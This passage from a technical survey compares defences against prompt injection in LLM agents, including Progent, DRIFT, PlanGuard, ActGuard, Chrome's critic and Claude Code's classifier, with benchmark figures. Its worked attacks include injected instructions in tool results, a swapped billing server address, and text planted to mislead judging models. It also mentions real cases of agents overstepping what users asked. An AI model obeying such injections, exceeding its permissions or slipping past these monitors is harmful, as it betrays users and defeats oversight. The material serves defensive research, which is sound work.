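Progent treats these two kinds of change differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ narrows *P* if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing *P* did not already allow. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. After each tool call, the current version of Progent proceeds as follows:

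1. A model looks at the request, the tools and the call the agent just made, but not the result. It decides whether the result could make a change of policy necessary. After a sent email, for example, the answer should be no.
2. If a change may be necessary, a model reads the result as well and writes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula holds for all possible values, compares the two policies. For each tool, it checks whether any arguments exist that the new policy would accept and the old one would block.
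4. If the new policy is a narrowing, the software applies it immediately. If it is an expansion, the software passes it to an approver, which the user can set to refuse everything, accept everything, accept changes for certain tools, or ask a person.

The model in step 2 reads whatever an attacker has written, so an injection may control the policy it writes. The solver, however, has no language model in it. Between two approved expansions, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

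*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It is only as strong as the initial policy, as a task from AgentDojo illustrates. In Xiang and colleagues' description of the task, a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels. The details are in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox.

Suppose the first policy lets the agent invite anyone, because the request does not give the username, and an attacker alters Bob's message (this extension comes from neither paper). The model reads the attacker's username and narrows the policy to that person. The solver accepts the change because the old policy already allowed that invitation. The agent can now invite the attacker but not the colleague. If the first policy allows no invitations, the solver blocks this change, but it also blocks the legitimate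 one until someone approves it.

The banking example avoids this problem because the lookup tool returns only trusted account numbers. Progent's solver does not check where the values in a narrower policy come from. A developer who wants that check has to write it into the rules by hand, for instance by accepting recipients only from the lookup tool.

### Progent with and without updates

On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues tested four ways of handling updates, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. Generic rules allowed harmless read-only tools throughout, and there were no handwritten bans.

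| Setting | What happens to the policy during the task | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | There is none | 39.9% |
| Updates off | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
| Accept every change | Narrowings and expansions both apply | 1.0% |
| Refuse every expansion | Only narrowings apply | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the first policy, since many requests in AgentDojo state clearly what the agent should do. Updating the policy lowered the attack success rate further, even when the software accepted every change, and also raised utility. The attack success rate probably fell because most updates made the policy stricter, while only 6% expanded it.

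At 6%, a user would also rarely have to approve anything, but the figure depends on the benchmark. AgentDojo has few tasks that need a new permission, and the generic rules already allowed the read-only tools. An agent that discovers one log file after another, as in the service-crash example, would probably need far more expansions.

Accepting every change is meant to represent the worst case, a user who approves without thinking. This may be fairly realistic, since most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. For manual approval, Shi and colleagues instead assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any rule that added a malicious address. The 0% result under manual approval therefore shows that Progent's rules can express the right restrictions, but not that users would choose them.

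Before the tests, Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that try to make a travel agent choose a different legitimate hotel. Booking a hotel is part of the task, so rules that allow only necessary tool calls would not block it. They exclude such attacks from Progent's guarantees, along with attacks that change only the agent's written answer.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), a model wrote all the rules without handwritten help, and the ASR fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description closely resembling those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

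### How DRIFT lets a plan grow

DRIFT starts from a stricter position than Progent because it also fixes the order of the calls. A task goes through these steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It breaks the task into subtasks and lists the shortest sequence of tools that would complete them. For each tool, it also writes a checklist of the required arguments and where their values should come from.
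2. The agent proposes its calls one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. The system compares each call with the sequence and the checklist, and runs it if both match.
3. If the agent proposes a tool that the sequence does not call for, a model classifies the tool from its description. It can be a tool that reads data, one that writes data, or one that acts on a third party, such as sending an email. The system runs reading tools without further checks.
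4. For the other two kinds, a model judges whether the changed sequence still serves the user's request. Its instructions give it the request, the original sequence and the current one, but no tool results.
5. If the model approves, the system runs the call and adds the tool to the sequence and the checklist. If it does not, the system asks the user.
6. After each call, another model, the injection isolator, reads the result and lists any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary software then removes those passages before the result enters the agent's memory, meaning the conversation history that the agent rereads before every step.

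The checklist covers attacks that use the right tool for the wrong purpose. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, an injected instruction to book one from London to New York would fit the expected sequence but fail the check on the arguments.

The isolator also covers attacks that don't change the agent's tool calls. Li and colleagues show an AgentDojo case in which an undefended agent read an injected instruction in some hotel reviews. It made its remaining calls correctly, including a reservation, but then put the attacker's content into its final answer. The injected text had arrived with the first tool result and was still in memory at the end. With the isolator on, the injected text never entered the memory.

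### What updating gains and what it costs

Li and colleagues then switched on DRIFT's parts one by one, running GPT-4o-mini on the AgentDojo benchmark. Because nothing else changed, this is one of the most direct measurements of what an agent gains and loses when it can change its plan. In these tests, they scored every request to the user as a refusal.

| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
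|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed rules | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Rules with updating | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Rules with updating and the memory filter | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Memory filter alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

Fixed rules stopped most attacks but lowered benign utility by about 20 percentage points. Updating the rules during the task recovered three-quarters of that loss but made attacks about 2.5 times as likely to succeed (both calculated from the table). Adding the memory filter cut the attack success rate to a quarter of that level, below the rate with fixed rules, and lowered benign utility by only about one point.

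Updating the rules raised the ASR in DRIFT but lowered it in Progent, probably because DRIFT starts with the shortest possible sequence and can only add to it, while Progent starts with a fairly broad policy and mostly removes permissions. The experiments also used different models, so the two sets of figures do not show which approach is safer.

When an agent deviates from its plan, DRIFT lets reading tools run without any judgement and has a model decide whether to approve writing and third-party tools. Li and colleagues did not separate how much of the recovered utility comes from each. If most of it comes from reading tools, a simple rule that always allows reading would have nearly the same benefit, without a judging model that an attacker could deceive.

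The filter, a single model, cut the ASR from 30.67% to 8.96% on its own and lowered benign utility by about two points. Adding the rules cut the ASR to 1.35% and lowered benign utility by another four points. A developer could reasonably choose the filter alone for an agent that cannot do much harm, but not for one that handles payments.

With the full system, benign utility did not change in banking, Slack and travel, but it fell from 82.5% to 57.5% in workspace tasks (email, calendars and files), a loss of 10 of the 40 tasks. The remaining successful attacks were also concentrated in a few areas, and banking had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 4.86%.

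The small differences are uncertain because Li and colleagues' overall figures are averages of the four areas, and the undefended agent apparently faced an earlier set of workspace attacks than DRIFT did. This is inferred from the decimals, since the undefended agent's workspace percentages fit fractions of 240 cases and DRIFT's fit fractions of 560. The difference in attacks could explain the gain of under three points in utility under attack, but the drop from 30.67% to 1.35% is far too large to come from it.

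Results also vary between runs. Li and colleagues published another set of figures for the same comparison on the project's website. There, updating the rules instead of keeping them fixed raised benign utility from 37.71% to 59.79% and ASR from 1.49% to 3.66%. As in the table, updating made the ASR about 2.5 times as high. But benign utility with the filter alone was 54.85%, nearly seven points lower than in the table, so a difference of one or two points between configurations means little.

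With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the full system barely changed benign utility, from 70.86% to 71.61%, and reduced the ASR from 51.68% to 1.66%. Because of its extra models, DRIFT used about 2.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in the tests with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks (calculated from the paper's totals).

### Tasks with three or more steps

Li and colleagues also found that fixed and updated rules had similar success rates on tasks of one or two tool calls. From three calls on, the success rate dropped sharply with fixed rules but stayed stable with updated ones. Most AgentDojo tasks need fewer than three calls, so the benchmark's averages understate how much fixed rules lower success on longer tasks.

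Longer tasks give the agent more chances to need a call that the planning model did not list. They are also more likely to depend on data the agent has to find along the way, and the comparison does not separate these two causes. Part of the drop may also come from DRIFT's fixed sequence, which has no conditions or fallbacks and so is more brittle than the branching plans that Foerster and colleagues tested.

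Six AgentDojo tasks are open-ended, meaning the user's request does not state the real task. In one, the user tells the agent to carry out the actions listed in an email. The undefended agent, again with GPT-4o-mini, completed 25.7% of these tasks, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL completed none.

In such tasks, DRIFT's checks have little basis for rejecting an attacker's instructions. The judging model has to decide whether a tool serves the request, but the request is to do whatever the email lists, so almost any tool could fit. The isolator looks for instructions that conflict with the request, and an instruction that an attacker has added to the same email does not conflict with it. Li and colleagues report how many of these tasks the agent completed, but not how many attacks succeeded on them.

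### The billing case under both systems

Nobody has run the billing case through either system, so the following is an illustration based on their published rules. In Progent, with the example policy above, the call to the old address fails. The agent then opens the documentation page, which a standing rule allows.

The policy model reads the page and writes a policy that allows the new address. The solver finds a call that the old policy would have blocked, so the change goes to the approver. Its setting determines the outcome:

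| Approver setting | Correct new address | Planted request to email an outsider | Attacker's server listed as the new address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every expansion | Blocked, so no chart | Blocked | Blocked |
| Accept every expansion | Allowed | Blocked by the standing ban | Allowed if the policy model adds it |
| Ask a person | Allowed if the person agrees | Blocked by the standing ban | Depends on whether the person notices the unfamiliar server |

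Without the standing ban, the second setting would also allow the email if the injection led the policy model to add a rule for it. A person reviewing the change might see both permissions in the same request and have to remove one. Checking these rules is still easier than vouching for the whole documentation page, because they list the server and the recipient explicitly.

In DRIFT, the planning model's initial plan has one call to fetch the invoices and one to plot them. After the first call fails, the agent opens the documentation page, which the system allows without a check because opening the page only reads data. The isolator then examines the page. It should remove the planted instruction to email the invoices and keep the sentence about the new address, because that sentence helps complete the request.

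The agent then tries to fetch the invoices from the new address. The result depends on how strictly the planning model wrote the checklist. If the checklist required the old address, the new call fails the check on its arguments. If it required only an address on the billing service, the call can go ahead as another read, and the agent draws the chart.

If the isolator misses the planted instruction and the agent tries to send the email, DRIFT may still block it. The system classifies the tool as acting on a third party, and the judging model compares the unplanned email with the user's request for a chart. It would probably refuse. But if the user had also asked the agent to email the chart to a colleague, the email would already be in the sequence. The judging model would then not review it, and only the checklist could catch the wrong recipient.

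The attack that swaps in the attacker's server is harder for DRIFT to stop. The task needs an address to fetch the invoices from, so the isolator may not flag the attacker's address as a conflict. DRIFT counts fetching data as reading, so unless the checklist names the legitimate server, it sends the request, along with any access credentials, without checking with the judging model or the user. Progent would treat the same address as an expansion.

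Both systems let the agent carry out the debugging task but check little of its work. A Progent policy has to allow code edits and test runs from the start, so it permits an injected edit as readily as a genuine one. In DRIFT, another round of editing and testing looks like a sensible continuation of a request to fix failing tests. The judging model is given the names of the tools but not the code, so it cannot recognise a malicious patch.

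### Which models read the attacker's text?

Xiang and colleagues object that Progent and DRIFT both let outside text influence a model that makes security decisions. They say Progent passes unrestricted tool results to the model that updates the policy, so an attacker can write text aimed at that model. They accept that DRIFT's judging model is less exposed, but argue that an attacker may still mislead it by steering the sequence of calls. One of them, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote the DRIFT paper.

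*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because the safety of its updates depends on how well the update model's prompt is written. It recommends a separate model that evaluates policy changes in isolation from the agent.

These objections apply fully to Progent's first version, which could accept any policy the model wrote unless the user chose to confirm it. In the current version, the update model still reads the raw result, but the solver limits what a deceived model can do. The objections still hold when the approver accepts everything, or when the policy already allows the call the attacker wants, as with the Slack invitation.

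DRIFT relies on restricting the text its models receive. The planning model works before any outside text arrives, the model that classifies tools receives only their descriptions, and the judging model receives the request and the sequences of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker can target only the isolator, which reads raw text but cannot call tools or talk to the agent. Its only output is a list of passages to remove, so an injection that deceives it can at worst leave malicious text in memory or remove useful text. When Li and colleagues tried to deceive the isolator, the ASR rose by less than one percentage point.

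*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a design that enforces the task's policy while the model generates its output, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model recognising the injection.

The two teams also criticise each other's systems. Li and colleagues point out that Progent leaves injected text in memory, where the agent and the policy model reread it at every later step. Shi and colleagues respond that DRIFT relies on a language model for its rules and has no deterministic check on changes to them, so it cannot guarantee that an attacker won't gain a permission unnoticed.

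Li and colleagues see an advantage in asking models narrower questions. Progent's model has to decide when the policy should change and write the new one, whereas DRIFT's models only classify a tool or answer yes or no. When Li and colleagues ran an earlier version of Progent with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o, its attack success rate rose from 2.20% to 9.39%, while DRIFT's stayed below 2% with both models.

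The restriction on DRIFT's judging model also limits what an attacker can tell it. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and an attacker can cause up to three unplanned calls at a fixed point in the task. The judging model could then see at most 1 + 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,421 different additions to the sequence, or about 13 bits of information. Like Kaer's failure messages, a list of tool names cannot contain an instruction.

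However, the judging model may approve a harmful call because it lacks the details that would reveal the harm. Suppose a user asks the agent to sort out a late delivery with a supplier, and the planning model lists only tools for looking up the order. An unplanned email would still fit the request, so the judging model may approve it without seeing whether it goes to the supplier or to an attacker.

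## Can a model judge a change of plan without reading what the attacker wrote?

A judge that receives only tool names, as DRIFT's does, can't detect a wrong recipient. Xiang and colleagues argue for a judge that receives more than names but never the raw text of web pages, emails or tool results.

Xiang and colleagues argue that rules such as "never write outside the workspace" are easy to write and enforce in ordinary code. In the billing case, the planner proposes to switch to `/v2/invoices/search` and to change the code that reads the reply. Software can confirm that the new address is well formed, but it cannot easily tell whether the address is relevant to the user's request or whether the change quietly adds a riskier data source. They compare this to image recognition, where a programmer can define an edge as a difference between neighbouring pixels, but rules that tell cats from dogs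 are so hard to write that people use learned models instead.

They conclude that a learned model has to make at least some of the security decisions. Because injected text can mislead such a model, they would restrict both what it receives and what it may decide. The judge would get a structured record of the task so far, which they call a typed trace, along with the proposed change to the plan or policy. For the billing case, its input might look like this (an illustration, not a format from the paper):

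```
request:  pull last week's sales from the billing API and plot the trend
trace:    1  web_get    billing.example /v1/invoices     -> error 410
          2  read_page  docs.billing.example/changes     -> untrusted page
change:   3  web_get    billing.example /v2/invoices/search
             path taken from step 2
```

The judge would then decide only whether the change serves the request. An attacker who wrote the documentation page controls only the path in this record.

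Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model rules out a complete formal guarantee. They point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, but don't obey an obviously malicious instruction in an unrelated social media post. They want agents to reach at least that standard, so that a successful attack takes knowledge and investment. A narrow judge should also be easier to train, since it has to withstand only one kind of structured input.

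### Two proposals without experiments

Xiang and colleagues propose two ways to apply this principle but report no experiments on either.

One approach is to separate recognising an instruction from deciding to follow it. The model would first write out every instruction it intends to follow. Software would then trace each one to its source by matching its words against the trusted and untrusted parts of the context, and apply the system's rules. Under the strictest rule, the system would block any instruction from outside data. Under a looser one, it would ask the user about each.

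To interrupt the user less, the agent could predict, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions. A software library's "get started" page probably should. The system would reject instructions found where it had predicted none. It could also keep a tree of completed and pending instructions, with their sources. A judging model would review each proposed addition, such as installing a certain library, without reading the page it came from.

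Xiang and colleagues expect that training a model to state which instructions it intends to follow is easier than training it to ignore every malicious one, and reduces its usefulness less. An attacker might try to stop the model from listing the planted instruction. Xiang and colleagues reply that this attempt is itself an instruction, which the software can trace if the model lists it. But the software can't trace an instruction the model leaves out, and word matching could also fail when the model paraphrases.

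Separating the two steps also lets the system decide what to do with the rest of a page that contains an injection. Xiang and colleagues think it should often stop relying on that page. In the billing case, the planted request to email the invoices would be a reason to distrust the new address on the same page, even if the address was correct.

Their other proposal is to have a model write a small checking program for each step. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its investor page. The program would accept a number only from the revenue cell of the right table, ignore all prose, and require the result to contain only digits and punctuation. Ordinary software would then run the program on a structured version of the page.

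This resembles the typed answers that Jacob and colleagues used, except that a model writes the format during the task, so no designer has to prepare one for each application. For billing, for example, the program could accept only a path on the existing server. However, the program relies on a guess about the page's layout, and it can't detect a false number in the correct cell.

### PlanGuard: a reference written from the request

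Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, built a system that judges an agent's actions against a reference. The agent itself runs in the ordinary loop and reads everything. A separate planner, which receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, lists the calls that the request justifies, including their arguments. Before the agent's next call runs, software compares it with this list:

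- If the call matches an entry exactly, it runs.
- If the tool is not on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a judging model decides.

The judge is needed because two models rarely write arguments identically. For example, the planner might write "last_week" and the agent "lastweek". The judge receives the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning, but no tool results.

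Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and for PlanGuard's own models. They told the agent to obey commands in tool results, so that the model's caution would not hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard reduced the ASR from 72.8% to 0%. Exact matching without the judge also gave 0%, but it raised false alarms in 27.0% of benign scenarios in one part of the benchmark and 38.0% in the other. Adding the judge reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

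These results show that the judge reduces false alarms, but they provide little evidence of whether it can recognise an attack. InjecAgent has 17 tools for user tasks and 62 for attackers, so the list of permitted tools probably stopped most attacks before the judge had to decide. Gong and Deng also report no task completion scores, and a low false alarm rate does not show how many tasks the agent finishes.

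PlanGuard leaves little room for replanning. The agent can reorder or repeat the listed calls and vary their arguments, but it can't use a tool that the planner left out. In the billing case, the agent couldn't continue if the list had no tool for opening the documentation. The reference also fails when a value in the request has to come from outside data. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but has nothing to compare the account number with.

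### ActGuard: a forecast of one step

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a forecast that the agent updates as it works. Each time the agent chooses a call, it also names one to three tools it may need next. A call outside the forecast can still run but triggers a different check.

If the chosen tool was not in the forecast, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the surprise. It splits earlier tool results into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the call. A small model then estimates how much each passage *s* favoured the chosen tool *f* over the likeliest forecast tool *r*:

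Δ(*s*) = (1/|*f*|) log [P(*f*) / P₋ₛ(*f*)] − (1/|*r*|) log [P(*r*) / P₋ₛ(*r*)]

P is the probability that the model names the tool given the full context, P₋ₛ is the same probability with passage *s* masked, and |*f*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the tools' names in tokens. In a hypothetical example, masking a passage lowers the probability of an email tool from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of a plotting tool from 0.2 to 0.5. If each name is one token, Δ is about 1.79 + 0.92 = 2.71. ActGuard sends every passage with a score above zero to a verifier, which is another language model.

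A sentence giving the correct new billing address could also score above zero, because it leads the agent to make an unexpected call. The score identifies influential passages, and the verifier has to decide whether they are malicious.

If the tool was in the forecast, ActGuard instead retrieves the passages that best match the call's arguments, such as an email address or a link, and sends those to the verifier. When the verifier identifies an injection, software masks only that passage, the agent chooses again, and the check repeats.

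Unlike the judge that Xiang and colleagues recommend, this verifier reads raw attacker text. It receives the request, the proposed call, all earlier tool results and the suspicious passages with their neighbours. Its only restriction is that it can do nothing except mark passages from the list it was given.

The main tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. GPT-5-mini was the verifier. Each cell shows the undefended agent's result, then ActGuard's:

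| Agent model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 51.1% → 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% → 26.7% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 14.1% → 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 5.4% → 0.0% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard raised utility under attack from 36.6% to 59.9% and lowered the ASR from 33.9% to 0.4%.

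ActGuard's benefit depends heavily on the agent model. With GPT-4o-mini, the ASR fell sharply with no loss of benign utility. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already resisted almost 95% of the attacks, so ActGuard had few left to stop, and the agent completed 6 fewer of the 60 benign tasks with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's benign utility, which is measured without attacks, rose fivefold, probably because ActGuard's instructions tell the agent to keep working until the task is complete. The instructions also tell the agent to distrust outside content, and the published ablations do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the checks.

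In an ablation on one area of AgentDyn, removing the argument check raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%. Many attacks therefore use a tool the agent was expected to call, and a judge that receives only tool names would miss them.

The choice of verifier affected usefulness more than security. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the ASR was 1.6%, but utility under attack was only 24.0%, lower than with no defence. This verifier more often mistook legitimate instructions for injections, and the agent lost information it needed.

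Planting text aimed at the verifier did not raise the attack success rate, although Wang and colleagues tried only a simple version of this attack. ActGuard increased token use by about a quarter and roughly doubled the time per task (calculated from the paper's figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

### Action checkers in Chrome and Gemini

Google uses such a judge in Chrome's browsing agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback and the planner forms a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

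Chrome's design also limits where a new plan can take the agent. For each task, a gating function that is not exposed to web content decides which origins (roughly, websites) are relevant. The agent may only read some of these, and may also click and type on others. The model doesn't receive embedded content from any other origin. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic first checks whether it is relevant. To prevent leaks through links, a fixed rule restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

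Parker says Google initially implemented a simpler version that tracks only the origins where the agent may act. He gives no attack success rates or task completion figures for the critic or the gating. The feature is now called auto browse, according to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes two similar checkers for the Gemini agent. Before the agent changes something on a website or in a connected app, the Action Safety Agent compares the user's request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. It asks the user to confirm actions with real-world impact. Policy Guardian covers shell commands and file edits, and passes ambiguous cases to a model that considers the request and the session history. It can suggest a safer approach, ask the user or block the command. Google does not say whether the session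 history includes text the agent has read, so it is unclear how well these checkers are protected from injections.

### The classifier in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most of the user's approval prompts. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes tool results, because hostile text arrives through them, and the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. If a file persuades the agent to send the user's credentials to an outside address, the classifier can block the upload without reading the file, because the user never asked for the upload.

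Because of this restriction, when the agent tries to act on a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the input, but this made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

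The agent can still replan after a refusal, because it receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides. In the debugging case, the classifier would have more information than DRIFT's judge, because it receives the commands and code that the agent writes. But file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, so it would judge a malicious patch only when the agent ran the tests, and only if no narrower user rule already allowed the test command.

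In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default on several plans and reported that the classifier now also receives facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. After these changes, the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks Apollo Research had tried against it, down from 12%. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved.

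Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average attack success rate was only 0.09% when the same models ran without permission checks, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier works.

### Judging actions the attacker has shaped

None of these judges is completely isolated from the attacker, because even a judge that never reads a malicious page receives an action chosen by an agent that did. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the classifier, so it scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them.

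An attacker could try to get persuasive text into the call's arguments. Gong and Deng think this is difficult because the agent would have to copy the text exactly, and a tool that expects a date or an amount would reject it. But an email body or a source file accepts any text, so it could contain an instruction to the judge, unlike Kaer's fixed failure messages. PlanGuard's judge also reads the agent's reasoning, which could carry the attacker's text too. Anthropic removes the reasoning for this reason.

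An attacker may not need to persuade the judge if the harmful action looks right. In the billing case, the attacker could list their own server, under a believable name, as the new address. The request, the trace and the proposed change would look the same as in a genuine move. The trace could label the name as coming from a page outsiders can edit, but a genuine new name on that page would get the same label. Reading the page would not help either, since the attacker wrote it. The judge would need to check a trusted source, such as the company's own list of servers, or ask the user.

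The judge's underlying model also matters. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) found that a checker built on the same model as the planner tends to approve the planner's corrupted plans, while a checker built on a different model catches more of them. PlanGuard used one model in every role. Google built Chrome's critic with Gemini, which also does the planning, and Claude Code's classifier ran on a Claude model when Anthropic first described it. Giving the judge separate inputs does not remove this risk, because two copies of a model can both judge the same bad action reasonable.

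ActGuard's results show that the problem does not appear in every test. When GPT-4o-mini checked an agent that also ran on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 2.5% for three verifiers built on other models. But the GPT-4o-mini verifier also flagged far more harmless passages, so its low ASR may be due more to flagging more text overall than to better judgement.

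## How do the hybrids compare with a fixed plan on the same tests?

Most teams test their own design on models and tasks they choose themselves, so comparing Kaer's scores with PRUDENTIA's is not useful. Only a few hybrids have run on the same tasks and the same model as CaMeL, the usual example of a fixed plan. Those runs use AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the newer benchmark from the ActGuard tests, and their results give almost opposite impressions of how serious the drawbacks of a fixed plan are.

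### Why AgentDojo suits a fixed plan

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, and Xiang and colleagues both count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing replanning. In most of the others, a planner can work out the sequence of calls from the request alone. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, the planner can tell that the agent will read the file and then send money.

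A fixed plan can therefore score at most about 94% on AgentDojo, and undefended agents rarely do that well. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.7% for an undefended agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model released in April 2026. Because the limit for fixed plans is higher than an unrestricted agent's score, AgentDojo can barely measure the benefit of replanning.

The outside text in AgentDojo's tasks also rarely contains instructions that the agent needs, so a defence can ignore every instruction there with little loss of utility.

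The tool filter, a simple defence that comes with AgentDojo, shows how forgiving this is. A model reads the user's request and picks the tools that the task seems to need, and the agent works with only those tools from then on. Li and colleagues, who built DRIFT, ran it beside CaMeL and two hybrids, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Utility under attack | ASR | Tokens used without attacks (millions) |
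|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| Tool filter | 50.4% | 7.6% | 0.49 |
| CaMeL | 35.4% | 0.0% | 6.09 |
| Progent | 45.6% | 9.4% | 2.60 |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 1.4% | 2.37 |

Choosing the tools once gave almost the same utility as DRIFT's repeated checks and used about a fifth of the tokens, but DRIFT was more secure on this benchmark.

### Why CaMeL has two very different scores

The CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the GPT-4o-mini run, CaMeL's benign utility was about 38%, compared with 64% undefended (calculated from the DRIFT paper's figures). CaMeL therefore kept about 92% of the undefended agent's utility in the first test and about 60% in the second.

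The choice of model probably explains most of this. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, can recover from a wrong argument or an unexpected format in the ordinary loop. CaMeL's planner has to write a working program with little feedback, and a weak model makes more mistakes that it cannot see. Foerster and colleagues also found that results depended on the planner when they compared nine models on screen tasks.

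DRIFT's own ablation gave a similar result. With fixed rules and the same model, DRIFT reached a benign utility of 43%, not far above CaMeL's. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from making GPT-4o-mini commit to a plan rather than from anything specific to CaMeL. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because different teams ran the two tests, and a rival team may not have configured CaMeL as its designers would.

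With GPT-4o-mini, both hybrids have higher utility under attack than the fixed plan, by 10 percentage points for Progent and 15.5 for DRIFT. With a strong planner, the fixed plan lowers benign utility by only about 7 points, so a hybrid can recover little on AgentDojo.

### What AgentDyn asks of an agent

Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to remove these advantages. Its 60 user tasks are split equally among shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Each area has nine or ten attacker goals, for a total of 560 attack cases.

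| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that require replanning | 6 of 97 | 60 of 60 |
| Average steps per task | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Average tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Average applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |

Every task also includes at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent must follow to finish. A shop may require a one-time password from the user's inbox before accepting an order. GitHub may reject an update because the code has changed in the meantime, and tell the agent to fetch the newer version first. In some tasks, an email contains a to-do list.

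The environment also reacts to the agent's actions. If the agent fills in a web form to request an invoice, an email with the invoice attached arrives in the inbox. The designers also placed attacks more carefully than AgentDojo's designers did. On a web page, the attacker can write only in an advertising banner, because an outsider could buy that space but couldn't normally edit the site's main text.

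### How much each design keeps

Li, Wen and colleagues ran 10 defences and 12 undefended models. These are the results with GPT-4o for the designs that restrict the agent's tools or plan. The last two columns are this comparison's own arithmetic:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Share of undefended benign utility kept | Share of undefended ASR remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
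| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% | 56.3% | 2.2% |

Out of 60 tasks, the undefended agent completed 32, DRIFT 18, the tool filter 5, Progent 4 and CaMeL none. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero therefore has little value here.

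AgentDyn is also harder for an undefended agent. GPT-4o's benign utility is about 71% on AgentDojo and 53% on AgentDyn. But adding DRIFT didn't reduce GPT-4o's utility on AgentDojo, while on AgentDyn it cut the number of tasks completed by nearly half, so a defence's AgentDojo score is a poor guide to how well it handles replanning.

The kind of task affects security as well as utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted AgentDyn's tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In the GitHub and shopping tasks, attack success reached 77.8% when the user left the action open. When the request specified everything, attack success never exceeded 25.4% on GitHub or 15.3% in shopping, under any defence or attack. The daily-life tasks did not show this pattern.

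### Where the completed tasks go

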